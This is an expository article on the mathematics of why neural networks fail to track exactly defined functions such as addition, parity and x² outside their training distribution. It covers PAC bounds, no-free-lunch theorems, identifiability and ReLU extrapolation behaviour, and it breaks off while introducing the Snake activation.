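# Why learned models fail to track well-defined functions outside their training data

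## Target functions, approximators and the limits of a test score

Machine learning means fitting a function to examples instead of writing a program for it. Many applications, such as recognising objects in photographs, involve functions that nobody can write down exactly. Other functions have an exact definition: the product of two integers, the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones), the result of a Go position under perfect play. Mathematics or the rules of the game determine the correct output for every possible input. A model can score almost perfectly on a test of such a function and still give wrong outputs elsewhere, sometimes on whole families of inputs. Researchers find these cases useful because any difference between the model and the function is the model's error, not the result of a badly chosen label.

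### The setting and the PAC guarantee

The target function f assigns one correct output f(x) to every input x in a domain X. The learner receives labelled examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn from a probability distribution D over X, called the training distribution. Training on these examples produces the approximator h, which also gives an output for every x in X. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and f disagree, {x : h(x) ≠ f(x)}.

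A test score estimates how much probability D gives to the error region. The tester draws fresh inputs from D and counts the mistakes. The score does not show where the region is or how many inputs it contains.

The standard theory of learning to this kind of accuracy is PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct", which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out as follows. The learner knows a class of functions to which f belongs, but knows neither f nor D. It receives m independent examples from D. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, it must output an h that satisfies

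Pr_{x∼D}[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

and it must do so for every D and every f in the class. The parameter δ allows for an unlucky, unrepresentative sample, and ε is the error that remains.

If the learner picks h from a finite hypothesis class H and h agrees with every example, then m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) random examples are enough for h to have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A hypothesis whose error exceeds ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm), which equals δ at the stated m. For parity functions on 100 bits, there are 2^100 hypotheses, one for each subset of the bits. With ε and δ both at 1%, 7,392 examples are enough, although the domain has more than 10^30 inputs.

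The saving comes from allowing some errors. The approximator may be wrong on any set of inputs whose total probability under D is at most ε, however many inputs the set contains, and inputs that D never produces do not count. Servedio tolerates ε because a learner might have to see every input to rule out errors in very rare "corner cases". He also defends testing on the distribution that supplied the examples, arguing that experience helps only in similar surroundings; an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah may be no better off in a rain forest. This is a fair account of what learning from examples can promise, but it does not assure anyone that the answer to a particular question is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The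 model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score does not guarantee that 42 is correct.

### Four standards, applied to an adding machine

Suppose a model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each input has six digits when written with leading zeros, so X contains a million pairs. Let D be uniform over them. Suppose also that the model's only mistake is to lose a carry that starts in the units column and runs through the tens and hundreds columns because the digits in each of those columns sum to nine. It gets 357 + 648 and 999 + 1 wrong, for example. There are 45 pairs of units digits that sum to ten or more, 10 pairs of tens digits that sum to nine and 10 such pairs of hundreds digits, so the error region has 45 × 10 × 10 = 4,500 members.

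The PAC standard is *low average error on D*. The adder's error is 0.45%, which is below a tolerance of 1%. It would get a perfect score on about 64% of tests of 100 random pairs.

*Low error on another distribution* means low error under some distribution Q of the inputs the model is used on. Suppose a shop uses the adder only for pairs that sum to between 1,000 and 1,008. There are 8,955 such pairs, and they include the whole error region, so the error under a uniform Q is 50.3%, even though f and h are unchanged.

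*No error near typical inputs* brings in a notion of distance. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, measure failure by

Pr_{x∼D}[there is a y in B(x, r) with h(y) ≠ f(y)],

where B(x, r) is the ball of all inputs within distance r of x. For the adder, let the distance be the number of digits that differ, and let r = 1. Counting the pairs that are in the error region or one digit away from it gives 90,900, or 9.09% of all inputs, about twenty times the average error. The formula compares h(y) with the correct answer at y. Much work on image classifiers asks instead that h keep the label of x throughout the ball, which would be absurd for addition, where changing a digit changes the sum.

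*No error anywhere* means an empty error region. On a domain this small, running the model on all million pairs is enough to check that. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) includes a brute-force proof that covers all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) valid inputs of a small model. There are 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, which is too many to enumerate.

Now suppose that the developers repair every mistake except 357 + 648.

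| Standard | Quantity | 4,500 wrong pairs | One wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average error on D | error under D | 0.45% | 0.0001% |
| Low error on another distribution | error on sums from 1,000 to 1,008 | 50.3% | 0.011% |
| No error near typical inputs | inputs with an error at most one digit away | 9.09% | 0.0055% |
| No error anywhere | size of the error region | 4,500 | 1 |

Ten thousand random tests would have a 99% chance of missing the remaining mistake, but someone who knows about it can still produce it every time.

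The standards in the middle are only roughly ordered, because correctness near typical inputs does not help on a distribution Q that puts its weight far from anything D produces. But requiring low error on every possible Q means requiring no error anywhere, since Q may put all its weight on a single input.

### Settled labels, and who can supply them

Servedio introduces PAC learning with the example of a child and a picture book, where an adult says whether each picture shows a dog. This works for ordinary pictures, but adults may disagree about a drawing halfway between a dog and a wolf. If they do, a model's "error" may only be an answer that some of them would not have given. This makes it harder to say that a model is wrong as inputs become more unusual.

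Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) uses the example of deciding whether one poker hand beats another. There are about four trillion possible pairs of hands, most of which no one has ever seen dealt, and the rules determine the answer for every one. Angluin uses the game to explain two kinds of question that a learner might ask. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input, here a pair of hands, and asks for the correct output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and asks for an input on which it is wrong, if one exists. If the learner proposes that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value, a pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample.

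When f has a program, membership queries take almost no effort because the program answers them, and any string of digits or legal deal of cards is a valid input. Angluin contrasts this with a system that learns to read X-rays of possible tumours. That system would have to create realistic simulated X-rays for an expert to classify.

Even with a program for f, answering an equivalence query, which asks whether h equals f everywhere, requires an exhaustive check or a proof. Angluin's practical substitute is to draw q random inputs from D and accept h if it gets them all right. A hypothesis with error above ε passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. But this substitute turns exact identification back into PAC learning, which can be far easier. An example is the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one binary string of length n and 0 on all others. With equivalence queries alone, restricted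 to hypotheses from this class, a learner may need 2^n − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. By the bound above, 1,847 random examples are enough for PAC learning at ε = δ = 1%. The PAC learner needs so few because it doesn't have to find the string. If all its examples have output 0, it may name any string it has not seen, and it meets the guarantee because both its guess and the true string are probably rare under D. Its hypothesis can therefore score above 99% and still be wrong on the only input where f is 1.

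Some well-defined targets take too much computation to evaluate. The rules of Go fix the value of every position, yet for most positions on a full-sized board no program can work it out. In such cases membership queries cannot be answered, and researchers can establish errors only where the position is simple enough to solve or where some check requires less computation. For example, finding the factors of a large integer may be infeasible, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Amit and colleagues require in their framework that verifying an answer take less computation than finding it, since otherwise the verifier could compute the answer itself.

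### Three ways to leave the training distribution

An off-distribution input is one that D never or very rarely produces. For a model trained on numbers up to 999, the sum 5,000 + 7,200 is off-distribution, but the kind of difficulty it poses depends on the encoding. If the network receives each operand as a single real number, the new values lie outside the numerical range of the training data, and the output depends on how the network's formula behaves outside that range. If the network receives digits one at a time, every digit is familiar but the sequence is longer than any in training. Producing correct outputs on these longer sequences is called length generalization, and it depends on whether the model has a procedure that also works for the extra positions.

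An input can also be rare in structure even when its length and digits are ordinary, as with a long carry in addition. If two numbers have uniformly random digits, the probability that a carry starts in the units column and runs through all the other columns, each summing to nine, falls tenfold with each added digit. It is 0.45% for three-digit numbers and 4.5 × 10^−20 for twenty-digit numbers. A trillion random twenty-digit training sums would have about a one in 22 million chance of including such a case, yet a person can easily write one by adding 1 to a row of twenty nines. This kind of input is the easiest to overlook because a test set with the right lengths and range of values appears to cover it.

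### What universal approximation guarantees

A natural thought is that a large enough network would have no error region at all. The results usually cited for this are the universal approximation theorems, which Cybenko and, independently, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. Let K be a compact region of d-dimensional space, which means closed and bounded, let f be a continuous function on K, and choose any ε > 0. Then some network g with one hidden layer satisfies

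sup_{x∈K} |f(x) − g(x)| < ε,

so that it is within ε of f at every point of K. The activation function, the fixed function that each hidden unit applies, must not be a polynomial. With polynomial units of degree k the whole network computes only a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units it has.

If the correct outputs are whole numbers, rounding removes any error below one half, so there is a network whose error region on K is empty. The theorem is hardly needed for addition on real-valued inputs, because a single linear unit with two weights of 1 computes the sum exactly.

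The theorem fixes the region K and the tolerance ε before the network, so a different region may need a different network. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) warns that users of the theorem often overlook the condition on K. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that approximation over the whole of space cannot usually be guaranteed without conditions on how f grows or decays. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) goes further than the theorem in concluding that a network contains no knowledge of anything outside the support of its data. The theorem gives no guarantee outside K, but it does not predict failure there either. The linear unit with weights of 1, for example, is correct on every pair of numbers.

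The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the good network. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical essay, makes this point and also questions whether anyone can even specify the right function for complex natural systems. We can specify addition, so the remaining question is whether a network can learn it. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 values of a wavy function of one variable, log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

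They also proved that the problem is not specific to any training method. Their theorem concerns networks of ReLU units (which output the larger of their input and zero) and requires a small error at every point of the domain. With 15 inputs, seven layers of width up to 45, weights bounded by 2 and a tolerance of 1/1024, any algorithm needs more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, even if it chooses each sample based on the earlier ones. For low average error, the number of samples need grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) expresses the same barrier as a limit on how fast the error can shrink. Even for classes of functions that small networks approximate extremely well, the largest error for the worst function in the class shrinks no faster than about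 N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving that error takes roughly a million times as many samples.

These are worst cases over a very large class, in which the learner knows only that some network of a given kind computes f. Addition is a far more special function, and knowing more about f can change the result completely. For example, if f is a one-variable polynomial of degree below m, its exact values at m distinct points determine it everywhere. In experiments with smooth functions, *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020) found that trained networks did relatively poorly on functions for which approximation theory gives strong results. The paper also proved that some architecture and training procedure would match compressed sensing, the best classical method in its comparison.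 *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) proves a similar guarantee by making the network imitate a polynomial method and training only the last layer, which is very different from how practitioners train networks.

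## Why correct answers on the training data do not fix the function elsewhere

The sampling results above assume the learner can draw examples from the whole domain, but training data often leave part of it out. A learner that has the correct output for every input D can produce may therefore have no information about the function's values on the rest of the domain.

### Counting the functions that fit

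A target function that maps 20 bits to a single bit has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose the training data give the correct output for all 524,288 inputs that end in 0 and include none of the 524,288 that end in 1. A function can output either 0 or 1 at each unseen input, so 2^524,288 functions agree with all the training data. At any given unseen input, exactly half of these functions output 1.

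Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, put the whole family into one formula. They code each bit as +1 or −1 and freeze one bit, x_i, at +1 during training. For any function Δ whatever,

f(x) + (1 − x_i)Δ(x)

fits the data as well as f does, because the factor 1 − x_i is zero on every training input. Other gaps in the data produce other factors. In one of their examples the target is the majority vote of three people, and the first two never both vote −1 in training. The product (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) is then zero on all the training data, and adding any multiple of it leaves the fit unchanged.

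Knowing something about the target reduces the number of candidates. Suppose the learner knows that f is the parity of some fixed subset of the bits. It can determine from the training data which of the first 19 bits belong to the subset, but not whether the last bit does, so two candidates remain. Every unseen input has a 1 in last place, so including the last bit in the subset flips the output. The two candidates therefore disagree on all 524,288 unseen inputs, and a learner that picks the incorrect candidate is wrong on all of them, even though it makes no mistakes on D.

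Suppose instead that the learner knows only that f depends on the number of ones in the input, not on their positions. The training inputs include every count from 0 to 19, so only the output for twenty ones is unknown. Two candidates again remain, but they disagree on only one input, so the number of remaining candidates is a poor guide to how large the error region can be. In the voting example, a symmetry determines the result for the missing case (−1, −1, +1). If flipping every vote must flip the result, this case has the opposite result to (+1, +1, −1), which the learner has seen.

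### What follows from the no-free-lunch theorems

The same counting underlies the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features describe each bowl, so there are eight kinds. A learner tastes six kinds and predicts whether each of the other two is tasty. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four possible outcomes, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average error is 1/2. In general, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its training set, including a learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has seen.

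This does not mean that all learners are equally good at learning a particular function such as multiplication. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, argue that giving every possible target function equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since it makes every unseen label a fair coin toss no matter what the learner has observed. Wolpert had argued that anyone who claims that the real distribution over targets suits their algorithm should prove it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that whoever introduces the uniform distribution has to justify it, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over targets would even describe. This reply is convincing for functions with an exact definition, such as multiplication, because they were not drawn at random from a set of possible functions.

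A weaker result, which does not average over targets, is that every learner that works from data alone does badly on some target where another learner does well. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a quantitative version. Averaged over all targets, a learner that has seen only half of the domain can do no better than guess on the other half, so its average error is at least 1/4. Some target must therefore give it an expected error of at least 1/4, and on that target its error is at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10.

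The usual response is to restrict the hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard many standard methods as taking both data and a class of functions, and judge a method by how well it does relative to that class. The PAC bound for finite classes shows how much the class matters. At ε = δ = 1%, the bound gives 1,847 examples for parities on 20 bits and about 73 million for all Boolean functions on 20 bits, which is roughly seventy times the number of possible inputs.

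But a small class does not by itself help with inputs that D leaves out, as the two parities show. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) explain that assumptions such as smoothness or sparsity are enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorems. The problem they study, continuing a function beyond the range of the training data, still arises whenever two smooth candidates are hard to tell apart within that range.

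### When the data do settle the rest

Let S be the support of D, the set of inputs that D can produce, and let H be the hypothesis class. The data settle the rest of the function under the following condition:

for all g and g′ in H, if g(x) = g′(x) for every x in S, then g = g′ on the whole domain.

Statisticians call this property identification, and *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) adopts it as its assumption about extrapolation. If the property holds and f belongs to H, then f is the only member of H that fits a complete set of correct answers on S. If it fails, H contains two functions that data from D cannot distinguish, and any learner will be wrong about at least one of them.

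There is a simpler test for a class that contains the difference of any two of its members. Two functions agree on S exactly when their difference is zero there, so S determines the function if no member except the zero function is zero on all of S. The same test works for parities, with addition modulo 2 in place of subtraction. If the last bit is always 0 in the training data, the parity of that bit alone is zero on all of it, and the test fails. Adding one example, nineteen zeros followed by a 1, fixes this. Comparing its output with the output for twenty zeros shows whether the last bit belongs to the subset, which determines all 524,288 unseen outputs. Without the restriction to parities, the same example would determine only one of those outputs and leave the other 524,287 undetermined.

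Knowing that a real-valued function is continuous and matches the training data does not determine its values elsewhere. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves that, whatever a learner predicts outside the training region, some continuous function fits the data and makes the error arbitrarily large. If the function must be a straight line, two distinct data points determine it everywhere. A limit on steepness restricts the function without fully determining it. If no function in the class has a slope steeper than K, two functions that agree on the training region differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it.

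The training data may also leave out combinations of values. If f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), the values of f along the two axes determine it everywhere, since f(x, y) = f(x, 0) + f(0, y) − f(0, 0). If f may also include a multiple of xy, those values no longer determine it, because xy is zero on both axes. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) proves that training data along the axes is enough to identify a model in a class with such interactions. But the models have random outputs, and the proof relies on the noise entering distinct interactions differently. It therefore does not apply to multiplication, which has no noise.

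### Exact answers and nearly exact answers

Identification assumes that the learner matches f exactly on the training support. Trained models usually match it only approximately, and a small error there may become a large one elsewhere.

Exact values at eleven different points determine a polynomial of degree at most 10 on the whole line. But if f and h are two such polynomials and h is only known to be within 0.001 of f throughout [−1, 1], they can differ by as much as about 262 at x = 2.

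The answer comes from the Chebyshev polynomials, defined by T_0(x) = 1, T_1(x) = x and

T_d(x) = 2x·T_{d−1}(x) − T_{d−2}(x).

The Chebyshev polynomials T_d satisfy T_d(cos θ) = cos(dθ), so they stay between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1]. Outside that interval they can be very large. For example, T_10(2) = 262,087. If we add 0.001·T_10 to a function f, the result is within 0.001 of f everywhere on [−1, 1] but differs from it by about 262 at x = 2.

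No other pair is further apart at x = 2. *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (Sachdeva and Vishnoi, 2013) gives a short proof, applied here to this case. Let p = (h − f)/0.001, so that |p| ≤ 1 on [−1, 1], and suppose that |p(2)| > T_10(2). Multiplying p by the constant T_10(2)/p(2), whose size is below 1, gives a polynomial q with q(2) = T_10(2) and |q| < 1 on [−1, 1]. At the eleven points cos(jπ/10), for j = 0 to 10, T_10 alternates between +1 and −1. The difference T_10 − q therefore changes sign between each point and the next, which gives it ten zeros inside the interval. It has another zero at x = 2. A polynomial of degree at most 10 with eleven zeros is zero everywhere, but T_10 − q is not zero at the points cos(jπ/10). This contradiction shows that |p(2)| ≤ T_10(2), so |h(2) − f(2)| is at most 0.001 × T_10(2) = 262.087.

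The argument uses the bound on q only at those eleven points, and *Sketching and Streaming Entropy via Approximation Theory* (2008) states the result in that stronger form. Someone who measures f at these points, with an error of up to 0.001 each time, can therefore be off by as much as 262 at x = 2. With eleven equally spaced points, the worst case is about 1,579. The amplification depends heavily on the class of functions and on the distance from the measured points. At x = 2, the error grows by a factor of 2 for straight lines and 26 for cubics. For degree 10, the factor is only about 42 at x = 1.1.

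Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all 20-bit inputs, so if the distribution D is uniform over those inputs, a parity with an error below 50% must be the target. This holds only if the approximator is itself a parity. A neural network trained on parity can compute a function that is not a parity and is wrong on only 1% of the inputs.

When two functions nearly agree on the training range, noise in the data makes it harder to tell which one is correct. Aguilar and colleagues compare sin x with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. The two differ by at most 0.007 on the training range, −π to π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. For two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference on the training range is ε, and n samples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure can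 guarantee the right choice with probability above Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.00145 when inputs are drawn uniformly. With σ = 0.1, a 99% chance of choosing correctly requires at least 100,000 samples from the training range. At x = 4, just outside that range, the two functions differ by 0.095, and 24 samples are enough.

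A network trained on noise-free values of the sine from −π to π had a relative error of 0.3% in that range and 156% between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges, unsurprisingly, because one of its inputs was already the answer. The same predictions would have been 99.8% wrong if the target had been the Taylor polynomial. The second network's low error between π and 3π therefore depended on an assumption built into the choice of inputs, which the training data could not supply.

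### Simple targets and the learner's preference

In practice, people don't train models on tables of random outputs. Multiplication and parity have short programs, so one might expect a learner that favours simple functions to find them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this more generally in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost no random string has a short program. Of all the ways to fill in the 524,288 unseen outputs, at most one in 2^99 can be described in 100 fewer bits than it takes to list the outputs. Real datasets compress well, and the team used trained networks to compress their labels. They also found a preference for simple sequences in the language model GPT-3, and even in untrained language models with random weights.

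This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't choose between the two parities. The error bound that Goldblum and colleagues derive for simple hypotheses is

error on D ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the shortest program for the hypothesis, in a self-delimiting code, and n is the number of examples. The bound concerns error on D. Both parities have short programs and no errors on D, so it covers them equally well. A learner that takes the shorter description will probably leave the last bit out, and if f includes that bit, the learner will be wrong on every unseen input. Goldblum and colleagues themselves separate learning problems that defeat a learner from off-distribution inputs that defeat a trained model. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a classifier built on simplicity does well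 on simple targets if the training inputs are broad enough, and gives an example in which badly chosen inputs mislead it.

What a model does outside its training data therefore depends on which of the functions that fit the data its training procedure tends to produce, and on whether that function is f. Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), similarly describes performance as the alignment between a learner and the actual distribution of targets given the training set. Simplicity alone does not predict which function a network will learn, because different networks learn different functions easily. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network tend to learn polynomials of low degree, which ignore an input bit that never varied in training where possible. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), however, describes a transformer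 that learned to use all its input bits although the last five never varied in training.

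## What neural networks compute outside the numerical range of their data

The architecture alone determines much of how a ReLU network with real-valued inputs behaves outside the training range. Far enough out in any direction, the network's output follows a straight line, regardless of the target function's shape there.

### Why the outermost pieces never end

With a single input x, a ReLU unit computes max(0, wx + b). Its output is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w, the unit's breakpoint, and follows the line wx + b on the other. A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant. Between two neighbouring breakpoints no unit switches on or off, so each unit's output is affine (a straight line that need not pass through the origin), and so is their weighted sum. A network with twelve units has at most twelve breakpoints and therefore at most thirteen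 straight pieces. Beyond the last breakpoint, the network's output follows the same straight line indefinitely.

With several inputs, each breakpoint becomes a hyperplane and the pieces become regions with flat sides. Deeper layers only subdivide these regions. Within a region, every first-layer unit stays on or stays off, so the second layer receives affine functions of x and its units also switch along flat boundaries. N units have at most 2^N on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves it cannot return. A ray from the origin therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) uses this lemma in a model of how single cells respond to interventions. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved the same limit for ReLU networks of any fixed depth in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How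 to Fix It*.

Take f(x) = x² on [0, 1], and a network that is exact at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with straight pieces in between. Ten units are enough for this. On a piece from a to a + h, the line lies above the target by

(x − a)(a + h − x),

which is zero at both ends and reaches h²/4 in the middle. For h = 0.1 the error is at most 0.0025. The last piece passes through (0.9, 0.81) and (1, 1), so it has slope 1.9 and follows 1.9x − 0.9. At x = 10 the network outputs 18.1, and the correct answer is 100.

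Using narrower pieces barely improves the output outside [0, 1]. With pieces of width 0.01, the error inside [0, 1] falls by a factor of 100, but the output at x = 10 rises only to 18.91. However narrow the pieces are, that output stays below 19, the value that the tangent to the curve at x = 1 reaches at x = 10.

### What more data changes inside the range

Trained networks do not space their pieces this evenly. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared them with the best possible arrangement. Lowering each line by half its greatest error halves that error to h²/8, the smallest possible on x² with equal pieces of width h. In 24 training runs across eight network widths, the largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times this minimum. One network with ten units, trained on x² from −1 to 4, had a maximum error of 0.270, while eleven equal pieces could have kept the error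 within 0.026.

Rocha and colleagues then kept the network at twelve hidden units and increased the number of evenly spaced training points on [−3, 3] from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of breakpoints with a noticeable change of slope rose only from ten to twelve, so most of the improvement came from better placement of the breakpoints. More data cannot add pieces beyond what the units allow, and it does not guide training to place useful bends where there are no examples.

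### How soon the straight lines begin

Counting regions shows that the output eventually becomes affine, but the last breakpoint could lie at x = 1,000,000. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives how quickly the output approaches an affine function by analysing what gradient descent produces. The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and takes infinitesimal training steps. Training then gives the same result as regression with a fixed kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The counting argument doesn't apply to infinitely many units, so the theorem is a separate result.

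The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network, meaning one with a single hidden layer, trained with squared loss. For every direction v there is a slope β_v such that, at the point x₀ = tv and for any step h > 0,

|(f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀))/h − β_v| < ε

once t is of order 1/ε. Here f is the trained network. At ten times the distance, the guaranteed bound on the deviation from the final slope is ten times smaller. The slope and the constant in the rate depend on the training data, so the theorem alone does not locate the start of the line. In experiments it started almost at the edge of the data. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) always exceeded 0.99, across various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

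The theorem applies to points far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) reports quadratic extrapolation for an evaluation point close to the origin, where the kernel behaves differently.

The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well under many training settings and, with suitable settings, also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along each ray from the origin. Rocha and colleagues found almost no error for |x| when the training interval contained the corner at zero. They add that a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but will not learn the other forty-seven from training on three.

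A linear target does not guarantee correct extrapolation either. Even when the data fit only one linear function, a ReLU network could fit them with a function that bends. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the kernel regime, 2d examples are enough for exact extrapolation if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. For random examples, the network converges to the target as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution has a connected region that meets every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when they restricted some inputs to one sign or held one input constant. The training data for an adding network do not cover every direction if they contain only pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, since no pair contains a negative number.

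### Graph networks and built-in nonlinear steps

These results did not explain how graph networks had solved nonlinear problems on graphs far larger than those in training. A graph network stores a vector for each node. At each step, it applies a small ReLU network to the vectors of each pair of neighbouring nodes, then combines the results at each node, usually by adding them.

Finding shortest paths shows where the success comes from. The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes d_k(u), the shortest distance from the start to node u in at most k steps, by

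d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If the graph network combines results by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn an addition, which continues correctly as a straight line. If it combines them by summing, the small network has to make up for the missing minimum with a nonlinear function. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, which included unseen graph structures and edge lengths, networks that took the minimum extrapolated much better. The choice mattered less within the training range, where a small network can approximate the nonlinear step.

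A one-layer graph network that takes the maximum over nodes provably learns to compute the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has, if it is trained in the kernel regime, all nodes carry the same features and the training graphs vary enough. Graphs in which every node has two neighbours do not vary enough, and networks trained on such cycles also did worse in experiments.

The nonlinear step can also be built into the inputs. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it left only nearly linear steps to learn. Predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. Logarithms similarly turn multiplication of positive numbers into addition,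 since log(xy) = log x + log y.

In all these cases, a person who knew the target function supplied the difficult part. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinear step takes domain knowledge or an extensive search over models. Rocha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model extrapolates only if it computes the target's mechanism exactly.

### Smooth activations and flat tails

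Many current networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Some of these, such as tanh and the sigmoid, level off on both sides. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network approaches a constant as the input grows in any fixed direction. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, give an exponential rate for this convergence in networks with one input and tanh or sigmoid units. The constants in the rate depend on the weights, so the output may still change somewhat before it levels off. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² over [−3, 3], where the target never exceeds 9, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

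GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A single unit approaches zero on the left and a straight line on the right, so one might expect a GELU network to flatten out on one side. But a unit with a negative input weight has its tails the other way round, and

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·erf(x/√2),

which grows like |x| on both sides (erf is the error function, which tends to ±1). In the network of 64 GELU units that Rocha and colleagues trained on x², 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180 instead of 40,000. Fourteen of fifteen further networks also diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights. Just outside the training range, though, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU or sigmoid network did.

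Some networks' outputs approach a constant instead of diverging. On eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs, Kang and colleagues found that as the inputs became more unusual, the outputs tended towards the single constant that would have minimised the average training loss. Such an answer is harder to notice than one that is far too large. Because of these results, Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers.

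When the only thing known about the target is a limit L on its steepness, a flat continuation has the smallest possible worst-case error. At distance δ from the data, the target may have risen or fallen by as much as Lδ, so predicting the edge value is wrong by at most Lδ, and any other prediction could be wrong by more. In *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, Hong and Kratsios (2024) constructed, for any target with steepness at most L, a ReLU network whose error at distance δ outside the unit cube is at most Lδ plus the small approximation error inside the cube.

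The bound limits the error but doesn't make the prediction accurate. On [0, 10] the steepness of x² reaches 20, so the bound at x = 10 is 180 for data from [0, 1]. A network whose output stays at 1 is off by 99 there, more than the straight line's 81.9. Hong and Kratsios chose the weights directly from values of the target on a grid, so their result doesn't predict what gradient descent will find.

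### Periodic targets and periodic units

If networks extrapolate poorly because their units don't match the target function, changing the units should fix the problem. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units extrapolated the tanh function, provided the training range was wide enough. Units that square their input extrapolated quadratic functions in two-layer networks but not in four-layer ones, since each extra layer of squaring doubles the polynomial's degree.

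Periodic functions are a harder test, because a straight line or a constant cannot follow a sine for long. The obvious repair is to use the sine itself as the activation function. Ziyin and colleagues argue that this makes training difficult. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima, and the gradient carries only local information. They propose a function called Snake that never decreases,

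Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a,

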